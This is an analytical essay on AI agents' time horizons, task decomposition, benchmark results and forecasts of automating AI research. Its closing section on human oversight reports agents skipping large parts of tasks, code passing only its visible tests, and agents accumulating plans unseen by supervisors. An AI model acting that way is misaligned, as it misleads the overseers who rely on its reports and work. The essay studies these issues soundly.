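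Tasks probably resist delegation most often because they depend on unwritten knowledge about one situation. A hospital scheduler may know that one surgeon always runs late, that a ward reports its free beds a day behind, and that two departments are quarrelling over the same operating room. A replacement who doesn't know this would make poor schedules for weeks. The scheduler could write much of it down before leaving, but she uses some of it without noticing.

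Other tasks involve decisions that depend on the whole work. If a novelist changes the murderer's motive, she may need new clues in chapter 3 and new dialogue in chapter 20. Another writer would have to read the whole manuscript, which might take ten hours, before changing anything safely. This obstacle is smaller for an AI model, which can take in a 100,000-word novel at once, provided the text fits into its context window and the model can use all of it.

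Some skills develop only during the task. Suppose someone has to transcribe 2,000 letters written in terrible handwriting. She starts at two letters an hour, improves steadily to eight over the first 100 hours, and finishes in about 290 hours. If a new person takes over every 20 hours, nobody gets much beyond three letters an hour, and the job takes about 770 hours. The task counts as decomposable under Greenblatt's generous cap of 100 times the normal labour, but not under a cap of twice.

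When a task needs a new idea, there may be no finished work to hand over. Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence, gives the example of a mathematician who spends a year on one conjecture. After six months she might have thirty failed attempts and a vague sense of why they failed. A replacement could read the attempts in a week without acquiring that sense. Several people could still try different approaches, and anyone can build on a lemma once somebody has proved it, but the work is hardest to pass on while nobody knows what the lemmas should be. An AI may still be able to do such a task, because a model that finds the right idea within an hour doesn't need to hand anything over.

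Slow or costly feedback doesn't prevent delegation. A forester who plants a mixture of trees won't know for decades whether it was a good choice, yet foresters routinely hand woods over to their successors with maps and records. But slow feedback hides bad handovers until it is too late to correct them, and it makes practice nearly impossible. When an agent fails at such work because of poor checks or a lack of training, the task can easily seem to resist delegation.

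### Knowledge that exists only inside one project

The commenter under *A bear case* who proposed replacing Alice with Bob was apparently Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher. He argues that models struggle where people would keep learning for months. This applies mainly to knowledge like the hospital scheduler's, which a model can find only in its context window.

He uses this to explain why models did very well on self-contained programming puzzles but less well on large existing codebases. A self-contained puzzle limits how much local knowledge can build up, however hard the puzzle is. He therefore wouldn't be surprised if agents succeeded at long tasks where everything they need at each step is on the internet. He expects the difficulty with local knowledge to last "now and forever".

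The weakest step in the argument is the claim that models will always handle a crowded context badly. Models have to read local knowledge before they can use it, but longer context windows, better notes or more training on such material might make them much better at using it.

A June 2026 update to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, which also appears to be by Byrnes, withdraws the word "plateau" but keeps the main claim. It compares language models to chess engines, which improve with every version but still aren't going to take over the world. On this view, language models may keep getting better at some things but always remain bad at others that matter a great deal. If so, the agents' success on large software projects isn't evidence against Byrnes's view unless those projects needed a lot of local knowledge.

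In the discussion of *A bear case*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project disagreed with the sceptics. He thought models had probably been getting better at long tasks in general and would continue to, because RL in many different environments should teach skills that transfer. He also suggested, with some hesitation, that being good at tasks like Alice's might already be enough to speed up AI research significantly. He wasn't yet convinced that Byrnes's distinction was useful.

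Thane Ruthenis, who wrote the original post, expected some transfer but thought it would stop at a fixed length. He had once expected reasoning models to learn a compact method that would let them reason productively for any length of time. But he saw each generation reach a limit that only more training could extend, and he expected the same of agents. Another participant, p.b., agreed with Byrnes but thought RL might produce useful agents where a model could already do each individual action and only had to learn to string them together. In effect, p.b. predicted that the benefit of RL would depend on how decomposable the task was.

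Kokotajlo's second point doesn't depend on his first. Even if RL never transferred to work that depends on local knowledge, AIs could still speed up research by doing divisible work. Greenblatt's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives some support for this. As Greenblatt understands it, much current progress in AI comes from fairly uninteresting research, so very fast engineers with mediocre taste would help a lot. Agents could already write efficient versions of precisely specified experiments, build internal tools, and test prompts against a benchmark that takes few resources to run. But most research at AI companies takes a lot of resources to check or needs taste, and he expects a moderate speed-up from the easy parts before something else holds the companies back.

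Greenblatt's estimates also bear on Byrnes's claim. Tasks inside AI companies should require a lot of local knowledge, yet Greenblatt thought agents' horizon on them was only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, and he didn't think the gap was growing quickly. If the need for local knowledge set a fixed limit on agents' horizon, the gap should have widened as horizons on METR's suite grew. However, a typical internal task may require much less local knowledge than running a project for months.

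### Whether people need practice too

In a discussion under one of Greenblatt's short posts, one participant suggested that people succeed at long projects because they have practised on projects of similar length. The participant said that good researchers have usually finished a few comparable projects, and that their philosophy students had trouble with long papers partly because the students had only written three-paragraph essays. If this is right, a model may fail at a six-month project simply because it has never done one.

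The reply was that people can often manage a much bigger project than any they have done before because they learn from the project as they go. Models could in principle do this too, but they need far too many examples. The first participant agreed that this difference is real but said that people's ability to learn from a few examples isn't specific to long tasks. Others added that RL might be efficient enough if software could automatically turn the current project into suitable exercises, which nobody can do yet. They also suggested that evolution may have given people an instinct for pursuing distant goals, whereas models have to learn this from scratch.

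The two sides expect different remedies to work. If models mainly need more practice, longer and more varied rollouts should help. If people succeed mainly by learning on the job, developers need models that can do the same, and training on more long projects may not be the best way to get them.

### Learning for twelve hours or more

*EdgeBench* (2026), by ByteDance's Seed research group, measures how much agents improve while they work. It has 134 tasks in science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Human experts' recorded effort averages 57 hours per task, with a maximum of 320. An agent works for at least 12 hours and can repeatedly submit its work to a separate judge, which scores each submission on hidden criteria and returns feedback.

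The researchers ran five models three times on each task. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time:

score after *t* hours = ceiling / (1 + (midpoint / *t*)^β)

The ceiling is the score the curve approaches, the midpoint is the time the agent takes to reach half the ceiling, and *β* sets how suddenly the score rises. METR's formula for success against task length has the same shape in reverse, with success falling as tasks get longer.

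A ceiling of 54.3, a midpoint of 50 minutes and a *β* of 1.06 reproduce the scores of Claude Opus 4.8 closely.

| Hours of work | Reported score | Curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 45.7 | 45.7 |
| 8 | 49.8 | 49.8 |
| 12 | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| 24 | Not in the main test | 52.8 |
| 72 | Not in the main test | 53.8 |

On this curve, another 60 hours after the first 12 would add only 2.5 points. Separate 72-hour runs with two models on 18 tasks also followed a curve of this shape, so agents seem to keep improving for days, but more and more slowly.

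*EdgeBench* explains the curve by treating a task as a network of small gains, each of which makes related gains easier. Early on, the agent has little to build on, and later there is little left to gain. With *x* for the share of the ceiling the agent has reached, the score grows at this rate:

growth in *x* per unit of log time = *β* × *x* × (1 − *x*)

Difficulty grows with the logarithm of time because the network is assumed to branch. Each step up in difficulty multiplies the amount the agent has to search, so it takes several times as long as the step before.

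The data fit this account well, but they fit three other S-shaped curves almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for this one. The averages are also smoother because they use the best score so far, which can never fall. Individual tasks had long plateaus and sudden jumps, and the researchers expect the law to fail where a task has strong bottlenecks. A mathematician's year on one conjecture is nearly all bottleneck, since her score would stay at zero until the breakthrough.

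The researchers also found that newer models learn faster. They chose 18 tasks on which models scored about the same on their first attempt, then measured how much each model improved in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold in 221 days, from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A trend line through the leading models gives a doubling time of about three months. Newer models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so they weren't just guessing more often. This counts against the view that models can't learn on the job, but two hours is a short time, and newer models may interpret feedback better simply because they know more. The comparison also doesn't show whether RL caused the improvement.

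### Whether those tasks resist delegation

One *EdgeBench* experiment measures the benefit of continuous work over fresh starts, but not over delegation. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 either worked for 12 hours without a break or made six separate two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs averaged 43.0 points, and the best of the separate attempts averaged 36.1. Each new attempt started with nothing, whereas a worker in a relay would inherit the previous worker's files and notes. The 6.9-point difference therefore reflects everything the agent had built and learned, including parts it could have passed on.

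A second experiment comes closer. Opus 4.8 worked on 42 tasks with a context window of either 200,000 or one million tokens, and could keep the same files and notes in both cases. The larger window's advantage was 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 after twelve, so notes evidently didn't replace everything in the context. However, the advantage shrank slightly over time, when it should have grown if the agent had been accumulating knowledge that it couldn't write down.

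The benchmark also favours tasks that an agent can improve piece by piece, because the researchers looked for work that supports continuous learning and gave every task informative feedback. In one task, a GPT-5.5 agent had to reproduce the published analysis of the first detected gravitational wave. The judge scored five components separately, including two waveforms and the motion of the objects that produced the wave. This scoring again helped to divide the task, because the agent could see which component was weakest and work on that. Only 27 of its 224 submissions improved the score noticeably, but together they raised it from 42.8 to 67.0.

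The mathematics tasks require large machine-checked proofs, which agents can extend a little at a time with guidance. This work is much easier to hand off than finding the idea that makes a proof possible. The games are more likely to resist delegation, because people typically need tens of hours to master them and much of what they learn is hard to write down. Opus 4.8 averaged 39.3 points on the games after 12 hours. Scoring differs too much between kinds of task to tell whether this is worse than its 67.4 on software.

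### Open-ended research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work with much less feedback. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the original researchers to grade the results as if for a leading conference. One question was how language models' personas are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle.

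Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, and extra computing credits for experiments. It could hand work to subagents and use the open web. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They resolved every obstacle except one fault in the scaffold, although nine of eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

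Both papers clearly failed: on a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. The agents started with ideas similar to the human researchers' but discarded them after small, weak tests. In the personas run, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other run, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Neither agent spent even half its budget for model use.

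These failures don't seem to come from missing local knowledge. A subagent that could see only the finished paper and a review form raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and it never recommended acceptance. The main agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats when they should have changed the experiments. Handing the project to a newcomer who was free to start again might have worked better than leaving it with an agent attached to its first result.

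Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI reviewers can reliably recognise good research, developers could use their judgments as a reward in RL and might make quick progress. The failures would then be partly due to insufficient training. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether these reviewers can recognise a good one or just reject everything. GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex failed in similar ways on one of the questions, so a fault in one model or scaffold is a less likely explanation. Two questions are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way.

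Better checks might not be enough, since Greenblatt's agents could easily check their AI research and still made little more than a week's progress at best. He had somewhat more success with small, fairly straightforward AI safety projects, where his agents completed pieces that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. The agents often made up for bad choices by doing the work far more thoroughly than a person would, including much that had little value.

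Agents may use budgets badly because they lack practice. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 too sparing with resources and Opus 4.6 too wasteful, and he points out that developers generally can't give agents as many resources in training as in real work. An agent that has rarely had thousands of dollars to spend may not know what that money can buy. He thinks skill at managing smaller budgets might transfer, so this may be one of the easier faults to fix.

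Agents also fail at much shorter work. OpenAI measured success rates on its own research tasks of two to four hours and four to eight hours. Fitting METR's formula to those rates, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of roughly a quarter of an hour. Both horizons are estimates, and the 80% horizon is an extrapolation, since it is far shorter than any task in the two ranges. Tasks this short hardly need dividing, but they could still depend on local knowledge of the company's code.

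### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index provides evidence from outside research by measuring how often an agent can complete a real freelance project from start to finish. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 self-contained projects in 23 fields, such as architecture, software and video animation, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work, or about 25 hours per project. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the projects came from 358 freelancers. A project counts as completed only if human judges rate the agent's result at least as good as a paid professional's version.

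When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Import AI (2026) and The Decoder report 16.1% for Fable 5. If all 240 projects were counted, the best agent's successes rose from 6 to 38 in about eight months. The newer models also had stronger scaffolds, so better models don't account for the entire gain.

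Resistance to delegation is a poor explanation for the remaining failures. Clients had already handed every one of these projects to an outsider, with a brief and some files, so the work can't have required much knowledge only the client had. A freelancer may still have needed to do the whole job alone, because an animation, for example, has to look consistent. But a person builds up far less context in 25 hours than in the months Byrnes's argument involves.

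Weak checks and limited training seem more likely than indivisibility to explain why these projects resist delegation. An agent can run a program's tests, but it may not be able to tell whether an animation looks right or a client would accept a floor plan. Developers also can't reward such work during training as easily as they can reward code. The rapid improvement on these projects fits this explanation, since new models and scaffolds can strengthen weak skills without making the projects easier to divide.

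### Why Byrnes's argument remains untested

Poor judgment and weak checks explain most of these failures better than the tasks' resistance to delegation does. More training might improve the agents' judgment, but it would probably have to be on the same kind of work, because taste has carried over poorly between fields.

These studies don't refute Byrnes, because none of them required much knowledge of the kind he describes. Kirgis and colleagues gave each agent a question it could start on as an outsider, the freelance clients had written their briefs for strangers, and the *EdgeBench* tasks came with everything the agent needed to begin. Researchers tend to choose self-contained tasks because only those are easy to give to many models. A fairer test would run for six months in one job, perhaps the hospital scheduler's, and compare an agent that works throughout with a copy that is reset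 every Monday and starts again from written notes. To find out whether agents are worse than people at building up such knowledge, researchers would also need to compare the first agent with a new human scheduler over the same six months.

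## What each explanation implies for forecasts

Having an AI do the hospital scheduler's job for six months would be a good test of the two explanations, but forecasters can't wait that long. They can instead work out what each explanation predicts and check which prediction is coming true.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours on every kind of task, and that this horizon will double every four months if RL makes agents better at long tasks in general. The table gives invented horizons for a year later.

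| What explains the gains | Divisible software | Divisible work in fields without RL | Delegation-resistant tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL helps on long tasks in general | 96 hours | 96 hours | 96 hours |
| Tasks divide into short pieces | 10,000 hours | 10,000 hours | 15 hours |
| RL mainly teaches models to divide work | 10,000 hours | 100 hours | 15 hours |

The jump to 10,000 hours comes from crossing a threshold. Suppose a project consists of a hundred ten-hour modules, each with good tests. An agent that can't write a ten-hour module will never finish, however long it runs. Once it can write each module within a few attempts, it can finish this project and also one with a thousand modules, which would take a person about five years. A slight improvement in the agent has therefore increased its horizon in solo time a thousandfold. Real modules differ in difficulty, so the jump would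 be less sudden.

If RL mainly teaches models to divide work, horizons will depend on which fields developers train on. A model that has learned to split up a software project may not know how to split up an audit of a company's accounts. Horizons would then be very long in software and grow in other fields only as developers added those fields to training.

Greenblatt estimates a far longer horizon on easily checked software tasks than on AI companies' internal tasks, which doesn't fit the first row well. But the gap isn't clear evidence for the other two rows, because ease of checking could also explain it.

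### How growth could outpace an exponential

*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extrapolates METR's trend by assuming a constant doubling time. If horizons keep doubling every four months, as they had since 2024, agents will manage a month of software work (167 hours) by the end of 2027. At the long-run rate of seven months, they will do so by the end of 2029. The post advises against extrapolating to horizons much longer than a month, because progress will probably speed up once AIs automate a large part of AI research.

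Growth is *superexponential*, or faster than exponential, if each doubling takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. The doublings then take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. Infinitely many of them fit into 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. With a constant doubling time of four months, a 12-hour horizon would grow to about six years of work in the same period.

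In the AI Futures Project's timelines model, a small change in how much easier each doubling gets can move the forecast by more than a decade, and differences that small are barely detectable in METR's data.

Error recovery is one reason to expect superexponential growth. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt argues that an agent that is general enough and keeps noticing and fixing its mistakes can continue indefinitely, so each doubling gets easier beyond some point. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake every 10 hours on average, measured in human working time, and any mistake it doesn't fix ruins the task.

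| Share of mistakes repaired | Average time between fatal mistakes | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 hours | 69 hours |
| 95% | 200 hours | 139 hours |
| 97.5% | 400 hours | 277 hours |
| 99% | 1,000 hours | 693 hours |
| 100% | No fatal mistakes | No limit |

If the share of repaired mistakes rises from 90% by one percentage point a month, the horizon first doubles in five months, doubles again in two and a half, and has no limit after ten months. But if training halves the share of unrepaired mistakes every five months, the horizon doubles every five months, which is exponential growth. The argument therefore depends on whether the share of unrepaired mistakes reaches zero or only keeps shrinking. A critic of the AI Futures model pointed out that no known method reduces errors to exactly zero, and that any remaining chance of an unrecoverable error keeps the horizon finite.

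Greenblatt thinks growth on easily checked software tasks is already well into the superexponential range, because mistakes in them are easier to find and fix. This is plausible for a program with good tests and backups, where an agent can undo almost anything, but less so for hospital scheduling, where nobody can undo an operation that took place in the wrong room.

### Whether a thousand-year task makes sense

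Another argument for an unlimited horizon assumes that AI will eventually be able to do anything people can. There would then be no task length at which people succeed and the AI fails, so its horizon would be infinite. A finite horizon can only become infinite if growth is superexponential at some point.

A sceptic replied that a thousand-year task is one that would take an immortal computer science graduate a thousand years to finish, with internet access but no help from other people or AIs. An AI that could complete such tasks 80% of the time would be a superintelligence, so the sceptic thought it unreasonable to expect horizons to rise rapidly to infinity.

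A defender of the argument answered that the AI would also get proportionally more time. It would only have to match the immortal graduate, a much lower standard than doing a thousand years of work overnight. The sceptic accepted this but said that the horizon then can't also drive the speed of AI development. In the model under discussion, the 80% horizon grew by 100 orders of magnitude within nanoseconds in 2029, and no AI could make improvements that large that quickly.

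The defender seems right that an infinite horizon is possible in principle, and the sceptic seems right that we would learn little about speed from it. But they may also have had different tasks in mind. An agent that reliably fixes one bug could spend a thousand years fixing independent bugs, because that work is a string of short tasks. Developing a new branch of mathematics over the same period isn't, because the work in year 600 may rest on a bad definition from year 3, and recovering from that takes more than noticing a failed test. An agent could therefore have an unlimited horizon on the bugs and a horizon of a few weeks on the mathematics.

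### The same forecast in solo time and team time

The unit used to measure task length can also make steady progress look superexponential. Planned Obsolescence explained in March 2026 that if team time is a better guide to difficulty than solo time, horizons measured in solo time should start to grow superexponentially "about now".

In this invented example, the horizon measured in team time doubles every four months. The example follows Cotra's view that software projects divide more easily as they get longer.

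| Months from now | Horizon in team time | Solo time for divisible software | Solo time for indivisible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| 4 | 40 hours | 80 hours | 40 hours |
| 8 | 80 hours | 640 hours | 80 hours |
| 12 | 160 hours | 10,240 hours | 160 hours |

After a year, the agent can do software projects that would take one person five years, and indivisible tasks that would take about a month. A forecaster might conclude from the software column alone that the agent will soon surpass any human researcher, but would see nothing unusual if given only the team-time column.

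The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on dozens of benchmarks, suggests that general progress was steady in 2026. Cotra put its recent growth at 15.5 points a year in January, and the AI Futures Project put it at 15 in August. This is consistent with ordinary progress having carried agents past a threshold on divisible projects. It is weak evidence, though, because benchmarks made up of short tasks can miss improvements that appear only on long ones.

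### How Cotra and Greenblatt changed their forecasts

In mid-January 2026, Cotra predicted on Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she guessed higher because growth might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance that the horizon would be under 15 hours, and a 20% chance that it would be too long for METR to bound accurately, probably around 40 hours or more.

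By early March Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon more than twice as long. She trusted the individual results more than the estimate. METR's suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four of them reliably.

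In January she had also put a 10% chance on near-full automation of AI research and development (AI R&D) by the end of 2026, meaning that the leading company could fire all its technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. Several forecasters told her the estimate seemed a bit high, but in March it felt about right to her again. She still thought automation was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026, because it would need progress in research judgment and creativity, but she no longer saw any solid trend that ruled it out for 2026.

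At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI R&D by the start of 2029. He cut this to about 15% in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), then raised it to about 26% in early April 2026 in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. In the later post, he counted AI R&D as fully automated if firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%, a stricter standard than Cotra's. He expected the 50% horizon on easily checked software tasks that need few new ideas to reach years or decades by the end of 2026. He put the 90% horizon at hours or days.

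Several leading models in a row had exceeded his expectations, and he expected a large increase in training compute during 2026. The large software projects also influenced him, but how much weight they deserve depends on why the agents succeeded. He took them as evidence that AI is more capable in general, that RL works better than he had thought, and that superexponential growth is real in at least one fairly representative field. If the projects succeeded mainly because they divide well, all three inferences are weaker. He also argued that agents with this skill could speed up AI research and that better scaffolds would get more out of existing models, and both arguments hold under either explanation.

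### How the forecasts have held up

METR's main suite can't confirm Cotra's figures of 24 hours or 100 hours, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In that sense, the outcome is close to the one she gave a 20% chance in January, that the horizon would be too long to bound.

She could score her other predictions more directly. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she reviewed on 13 August ten predictions about specific tasks, and judged that AI was progressing on those tasks 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. Mathematics was clearly ahead of her predictions. Several systems got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July, and agents found machine-checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. Games were a bit ahead and video was roughly on track, but no agent was close to organising a wedding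 for 100 guests.

A pure decomposition explanation does not easily account for this pattern. Planning a wedding divides fairly well into finding a venue, choosing a caterer and seating the guests, while parts of a hard proof are difficult to delegate before someone has found the main idea. Cotra expects agents' poor reliability and judgment to cause serious problems in a real project the size of a wedding. Checking and training seem to explain the contrast better, since a program can check a formal proof and developers can reward a model for producing one that passes. Cotra also notes that she chose tasks that were easy to specify, which favours AI.

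She didn't automatically raise her odds of the extreme outcomes after this review, though she thought nothing so far in 2026 had ruled out runaway AI progress that year. Her 10% estimate for near-full automation by December now looks too high. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the company's internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

Greenblatt's forecast of years to decades is harder to judge, because nobody has timed people on a representative set of such tasks. The best-documented success, gotree, is a project of four months at most.

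### Speeding up a mixed project

Most real projects, including AI research, contain both divisible and delegation-resistant work. Suppose 70% of a 1,000-hour project is divisible and AI does it 20 times as fast, while the other 30% goes only twice as fast. The divisible work takes 35 hours and the rest takes 150, so the project takes 185 hours and goes about 5.4 times as fast. With *p* for the divisible share, *a* for its speed-up and *b* for the speed-up of the rest:

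overall speed-up = 1 / (p/a + (1 − p)/b)

If only half the project is divisible and AI doesn't help with the other half, the same agent saves much less time. The divisible half takes 25 hours and the rest still takes 500, so the whole project goes about 1.9 times as fast.

Further progress on divisible work soon adds little to the overall speed-up. If AI did the divisible part of the first project instantly, the overall speed-up would rise only from 5.4 to 6.7. Doubling the speed-up on the resistant part, from twice to four times as fast, would raise it to 9.1. Small gains on resistant work therefore matter more for forecasts than another record on divisible software.

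The formula assumes that the project still needs the same mix of work. Greenblatt considers an extreme case in which AIs do easily checked tasks a trillion times more cheaply and quickly than people but are no better than current AIs at anything else. He thinks AI research would speed up enormously, probably through different methods from today's, such as vast numbers of small experiments. The formula would allow at most a doubling in the second project above. He may be right that enough cheap labour can replace some judgment, but his agents made only about a week's progress on an easily checked AI research problem.

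### Forecasting without the time horizon

The AI Futures Project has moved away from the time horizon partly because the shape of its trend is so disputed. Its *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) still called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence about the automation of coding. The group forecasts when an *Automated Coder* will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents progressed faster than expected. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. One of the forecasters said in the discussion that a very obviously superexponential METR trend would shorten their timelines a lot. The decomposition explanation suggests an exception if the trend appears only on divisible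 projects, because it could then come from measuring those projects by how long they would take one person working alone.

In August, the AI Futures Project said it was relying less on time horizons because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and because people disagree strongly about how superexponential the growth should be. It now gives the most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. It also uses AI companies' revenue and the time horizon.

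In the simple version of the uplift forecast, uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in spring 2028. The starting value is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who valued AI were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees reported an uplift of about 4 in a survey. With the same doubling time and target, starting from 1.2 would delay the milestone to spring 2029, while starting from 4 would bring it forward to autumn 2027.

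Forecasting with uplift avoids the choice between solo and team time, but the decomposition explanation still matters. If 30% of coding is hard to delegate to AIs and never gets more than twice as fast, overall uplift can't exceed 6.7 and will never reach 20. The trend would look exponential for a while and then flatten. The full model has no such permanent ceiling because it assumes that AIs will eventually be able to do every coding task. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, acknowledges that uplift could grow more slowly if AIs' judgment or alignment improves more slowly than their technical skill.

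In a related objection, a reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's update argued that a company with no programmers might still produce nothing, however much AI speeds up a programmer. The reply was that AIs are gradually taking over more of the work, so uplift should show how close they are to doing all of it. That reasoning works if the last tasks AIs take over are like the earlier ones, but tasks that are hard to delegate may not be.

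All three methods give similar dates for the Automated Coder. The group finds this somewhat encouraging but admits that the forecasters may have unconsciously chosen parameters that confirmed their existing views. It also compared events with *AI 2027*, its 2025 scenario, and found that progress was roughly 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario predicted. The group's forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so a deliberate slowdown would delay the dates without showing that the model was wrong.

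### AI research and human oversight

Strong decomposition effects don't imply slow progress in AI research. Greenblatt noted that AIs with a decomposed horizon of only a week could speed up that research a lot. People would still supply the ideas and some of the judgment, but he expected that, with moderately better taste, AIs could run large parts of a project for the equivalent of months of human work. He was unsure how much a company can achieve when it has far more labour but must split every task into small pieces.

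He sees the cost of experiments as the main limit. An AI would need research taste at least as good as that of the best human experts to get more from an expensive training run than they can, and he thought this was at least several years away at the current rate. Another commenter on his post thought that AI help mostly brings forward discoveries that more computing power would soon have made possible anyway. On this view, AI help might move a discovery from 2029 to 2028, but it would bring one expected in 2035 forward by at most a year. Capable agents would have a larger effect through their revenue, which would pay for more computers.

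The commenter who proposed limiting each worker's hours predicted that, if decomposition explains AI success on long tasks, AIs would be weaker at learning on the job and would perform well mostly in areas close to their training. Work that can be divided would speed up far more than other work. Automating AI research would take a lot of tedious engineering, people would stay closely involved until later in the process, and there would probably be less reason to worry about alignment early on.

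The comment doesn't explain the link to alignment, but working in short stints would probably make agents easier to supervise. An agent that restarts often has to write its plans in notes, which people can read, and a person who divides the work can inspect each piece. If RL instead gives models a general ability to pursue a goal for months, a single agent could build up knowledge and plans that its supervisors never see.

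But dividing the work doesn't make the agents trustworthy. Greenblatt reports that what he calls mundane misalignment, such as agents skipping large parts of a task, seriously reduces productivity even though his scaffold splits up the work. People who check only the finished pieces could also miss a problem that appears when the pieces are combined, as in the database program that passed all its visible tests.

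The closer human involvement might not last long either. The same commenter thought that, even on a conservative extrapolation of time horizons, AIs would strictly outperform people on virtual projects in two to four years and reach rough parity somewhat earlier.
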